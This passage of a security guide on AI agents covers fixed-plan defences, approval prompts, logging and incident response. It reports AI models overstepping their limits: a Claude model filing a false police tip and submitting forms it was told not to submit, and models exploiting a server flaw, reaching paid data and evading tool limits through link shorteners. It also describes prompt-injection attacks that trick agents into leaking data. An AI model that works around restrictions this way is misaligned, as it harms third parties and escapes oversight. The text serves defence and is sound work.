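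Letting only a yes or no through from untrusted content is a sensible compromise. An attacker may still cause a wrong answer, but can't fit a new instruction into it.

Computer use is harder to defend with a plan made in advance, because an assistant normally looks at the screen before each click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out all the branches beforehand, including what to do if a login page or an error message appears. Their system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models, so the loss was far greater than on AgentDojo. They also found a new attack in which a hostile page, though unable to add a step to the plan, displays a false button or message that leads the assistant down the wrong branch.

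### Which tasks suit these designs

Whether a defence can work depends on whether the untrusted text only supplies information for an action the user has already chosen or has to determine the action itself. In a few tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, the user asks the assistant to do whatever an email says. CaMeL can't complete these safely, and a better planner wouldn't help, because the assistant can't know which actions to take until it reads the email.

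| Task | What the untrusted text decides | Does a fixed plan suit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise tomorrow's meetings | The wording of the summary | Yes, though the summary may be false |
| Send a colleague a file named in the notes | The address and file name | Yes, with a rule on who may receive the file |
| Copy a potassium result into a draft note | One number | Yes, with a check against the laboratory's record |
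| Sort bug reports | One label from a fixed list | Yes: the worst result is a wrong label |
| Buy or sell a share after reading the news | Whether to trade | Partly: the plan can limit the share and the amount |
| Fix a bug that a stranger has reported | What code to write | Partly: the plan can limit where the code goes |
| Do what a customer's email asks | Which tools to use | No |

Many valuable uses of assistants are near the bottom of the table. For a trading assistant, a fixed plan can ensure that a news story about Ford leads only to a trade of at most $500 in Ford shares, and never to an email containing the customer's holdings. The assistant still needs to check for false news.

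A deployer can often move a task up the table by dividing it. For example, a company can write a fixed plan for each of five types of request, such as a refund or a change of address, and have the reading model sort each customer's email into one of those types, instead of letting an assistant do what the email asks. The refund plan can pay only the card used for the original purchase, whatever the email says. Customers with unusual requests then have to wait for an employee.

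## Human approval, logs and recovery

An employee checking an unusual refund, a customer approving a trade or a doctor signing a draft order can catch an attack that got past the model's training, the filters and the fixed plan. But people can only catch what they can see, and they become less attentive as they review more requests.

### What an approval request has to show

According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), approval prompts that offer no context, like the defaults in ChatGPT Actions and Manus, leave users essentially guessing. Most products show the raw command on a single line. MCP lets a server request confirmation, but the host decides what the user sees.

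To make a real decision, a person needs to know the exact action, its target, its size and the text that led the assistant to propose it:

| | Vague request | Precise request |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | Allow the assistant to place an order? | Buy 40 shares of a small mining company at up to $12.50 each. Total $500, a quarter of the account. Based on one post on X, with no second source. |
| Prescription | Approve medication order? | Amoxicillin 500 mg, three times a day for seven days, for the patient named here. Penicillin is on the allergy list. The only evidence against the allergy is a line in a referral letter. |
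| Code release | Run `npm publish`? | Publish version 2.4.1 to the public npm library. Changes three files, one of them unrelated to the bug. Based on an issue from an account opened yesterday. |

The host's software should take these details from the tool call and the records, because a misled assistant may describe a harmful action as harmless. If the recipient or the amount changes after approval, the host has to request approval again. The source is the hardest detail to supply, since a model can't reliably identify which sentence influenced it, but the software can at least list the outside material the assistant read before proposing the action.

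A request for approval can look safe when earlier steps have made the action harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden text in a supplier's note makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine unless the user knows how the agent made the file.

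The researchers tested four displays on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's rules:

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Inputs, the user's original rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
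| The same facts, organised around their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of organising that information is uncertain, because each group had only 20 people and the likely range for the adjusted difference includes zero. Even with the best display, the volunteers approved about a quarter of the forbidden requests. Real users would probably do worse, since they may see hundreds of harmless requests before a forbidden one.

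The last display also needs software that tracks which data went into each file. Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89.2% of violations in a separate test, and a reviewer gets no warning about the rest. When the monitor blocked actions itself, one agent's rate of harmful effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

### How carefully people review requests

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are safe, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

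Auto mode, the automated check that now replaces most of these prompts, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers caught only six of the commands it allowed, so adding their review would have raised the total to 943. However, the testers might have been more careful if their own code had been at risk, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

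Frequent prompts also lead people to turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but can run anything hidden in the script.

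Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A host therefore shouldn't treat a long run of approvals as evidence that the user trusts the assistant. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent continued with another approach. A refusal needs to block the outcome, or the assistant may reach it with a different command.

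People also tend to accept a computer's recommendation without checking it, which researchers call automation bias. A doctor shown a complete draft, with a dose and a reason, may check it less carefully than they would work out the dose themselves. Hossain and colleagues cite research showing that explanations can increase overreliance unless they make the recommendation easier to verify. The prompts in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describe the action without recommending approval, which is a sensible default.

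### Fewer requests

If people stop reading after 50 prompts, five prompts about important actions may protect them better. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections probably concern the approach rather than safety, but they show that users read some requests.

Fewer prompts help only if the software picks the right ones. Auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester experiment. It also missed 7% of synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, even after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. All these figures come from coding, and doctors or investors may behave differently.

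*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes using software to sort actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. The software always refuses forbidden actions, automatically allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. For these reviewers, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests deliberate friction, moving them between tasks and monitoring for low-quality approvals.

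### When an action becomes permanent

A customer can cancel a share order until it goes through. After that, a customer who bought 40 mining shares at $12.50 each and sells them at $10 each loses $100.

A doctor can delete a draft prescription, and a pharmacist can stop a signed one. Once the patient has taken the drug, staff can only treat its effects.

Developers can withdraw a bad release, but copies already installed keep running. They can also replace a leaked key within minutes, but they can't recall data that a thief has already copied with it.

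In all of these cases, approval is most useful just before the action becomes hard to undo. Checking afterwards is enough if the deployer can afford the loss in the meantime and:

time to notice + time to correct < time until the harm becomes permanent

Suppose an assistant edits code on Monday, a developer reviews all changes on Tuesday, and the company releases the new version on Friday. The edit needs no approval in advance, but it would if the company released every change within minutes.

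| Action | When to check it |
|---|---|
| Look up one patient's test results for the current task | Afterwards, from the log |
| Draft a medication order | Afterwards, because it has no effect until a doctor signs |
| Send a medication order to the pharmacy | Before |
| Edit code on a separate branch | Afterwards, but before anyone merges it |
| Publish a release or delete live data | Before |
| Make a small trade in a heavily traded share | Afterwards, with a daily limit as well as a limit per order |
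| Make a large trade, or any trade in a thinly traded share | Before |
| Send private data to a new recipient | Before, because nobody can recall it |

*Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that permission prompts show whether the user could recover from the action and warn more strongly when recovery would be difficult. A Robinhood customer who switches off trade approvals depends on noticing a bad trade quickly.

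### A false police tip

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. No attacker was involved. Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data or buying anything, but not submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page, although Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page described no suspect.

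Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police hadn't known about it and called the delay unacceptable. The tip did little harm because it was marked as spam in the website's records and nobody forwarded it to investigators. Otherwise, detectives could have spent up to 81 days on a false lead.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers this and other cases. Claude models also used a software flaw to run commands on a server, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and attributed most of the cases to what it calls persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given.

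An assistant shouldn't decide when to ask for approval, because it can misjudge which step is final. Search Engine Journal reports that Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of a form, but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. Software outside the model has to recognise the final request and hold it until a person approves.

Keeping records doesn't guarantee that anyone finds a problem. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached the internet during security tests, and found three incidents of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found only in August, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no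 others as serious.

A check that runs during the task can act much sooner. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that looks for attempts to escape a testing environment. When it finds one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

### What the log has to contain

To reconstruct an incident, investigators need a record of:

- the user, the assistant, the model version and the account whose permissions it used
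- the tool, its server and exact version, and a fingerprint of its description
- the exact inputs to each call
- the result, including any error
- the outside text the model had read, in the form it received, and where each piece came from
- who approved the action, when, and what the screen showed them.

The NSA likewise recommends logging exact parameters and identities, with hashes of results where feasible.

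For the referral letter with a hidden line, the extracted text would reveal the attack, and the approval record would show whether the patient's penicillin allergy was on the screen when the doctor signed.

Such a log is also a second copy of the patient's record or the customer's finances, and technical staff who can't access the original may be able to read it. It should never contain passwords or tokens. A hospital can log a link to the entry in the patient's record and a fingerprint (hash) of its contents instead of the patient data itself. The hospital can later use the fingerprint to prove that someone changed the entry, but not to recover deleted text. The fingerprint also hides short values such as dates of birth poorly, because anyone can calculate the fingerprint of every possible date and look for a match.

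A reasonable compromise is to keep outside text in full, in a separate store that few people can open, and delete it after a set period. That period has to be longer than it usually takes to discover an incident. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 30 days, the record of the police tip would have disappeared six weeks before anyone looked for it. The assistant must not be able to edit or delete the log.

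### Responding to an incident

1. **Stop the assistant.** End its sessions and scheduled tasks, and cancel any orders still waiting. Anthropic stopped all of its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. Pause temporary machines without deleting them, since they may hold evidence.
2. **Revoke its tokens.** The NSA notes that MCP doesn't specify how to do this, so a deployer should practise beforehand. Some servers check tokens without contacting the authorization server and may accept a revoked one until it expires. Test that the old token no longer works, to avoid a mistake like Cline's.
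3. **Preserve the logs.** Copy them to storage that the assistant's accounts can't reach, along with its saved memory and the tool descriptions it had loaded. Suspend automatic deletion.
4. **Trace the affected actions.** Find every session that read the hostile text, then everything those sessions wrote or sent. In a hospital, this includes summaries saved in the chart.
5. **Notify the people affected.** A patient may need treatment, and a customer may need to change a password. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally gives organisations 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to tell the regulator. HIPAA gives them up to 60 days after discovery to tell patients, and counts a breach as discovered once reasonable diligence would have revealed it.
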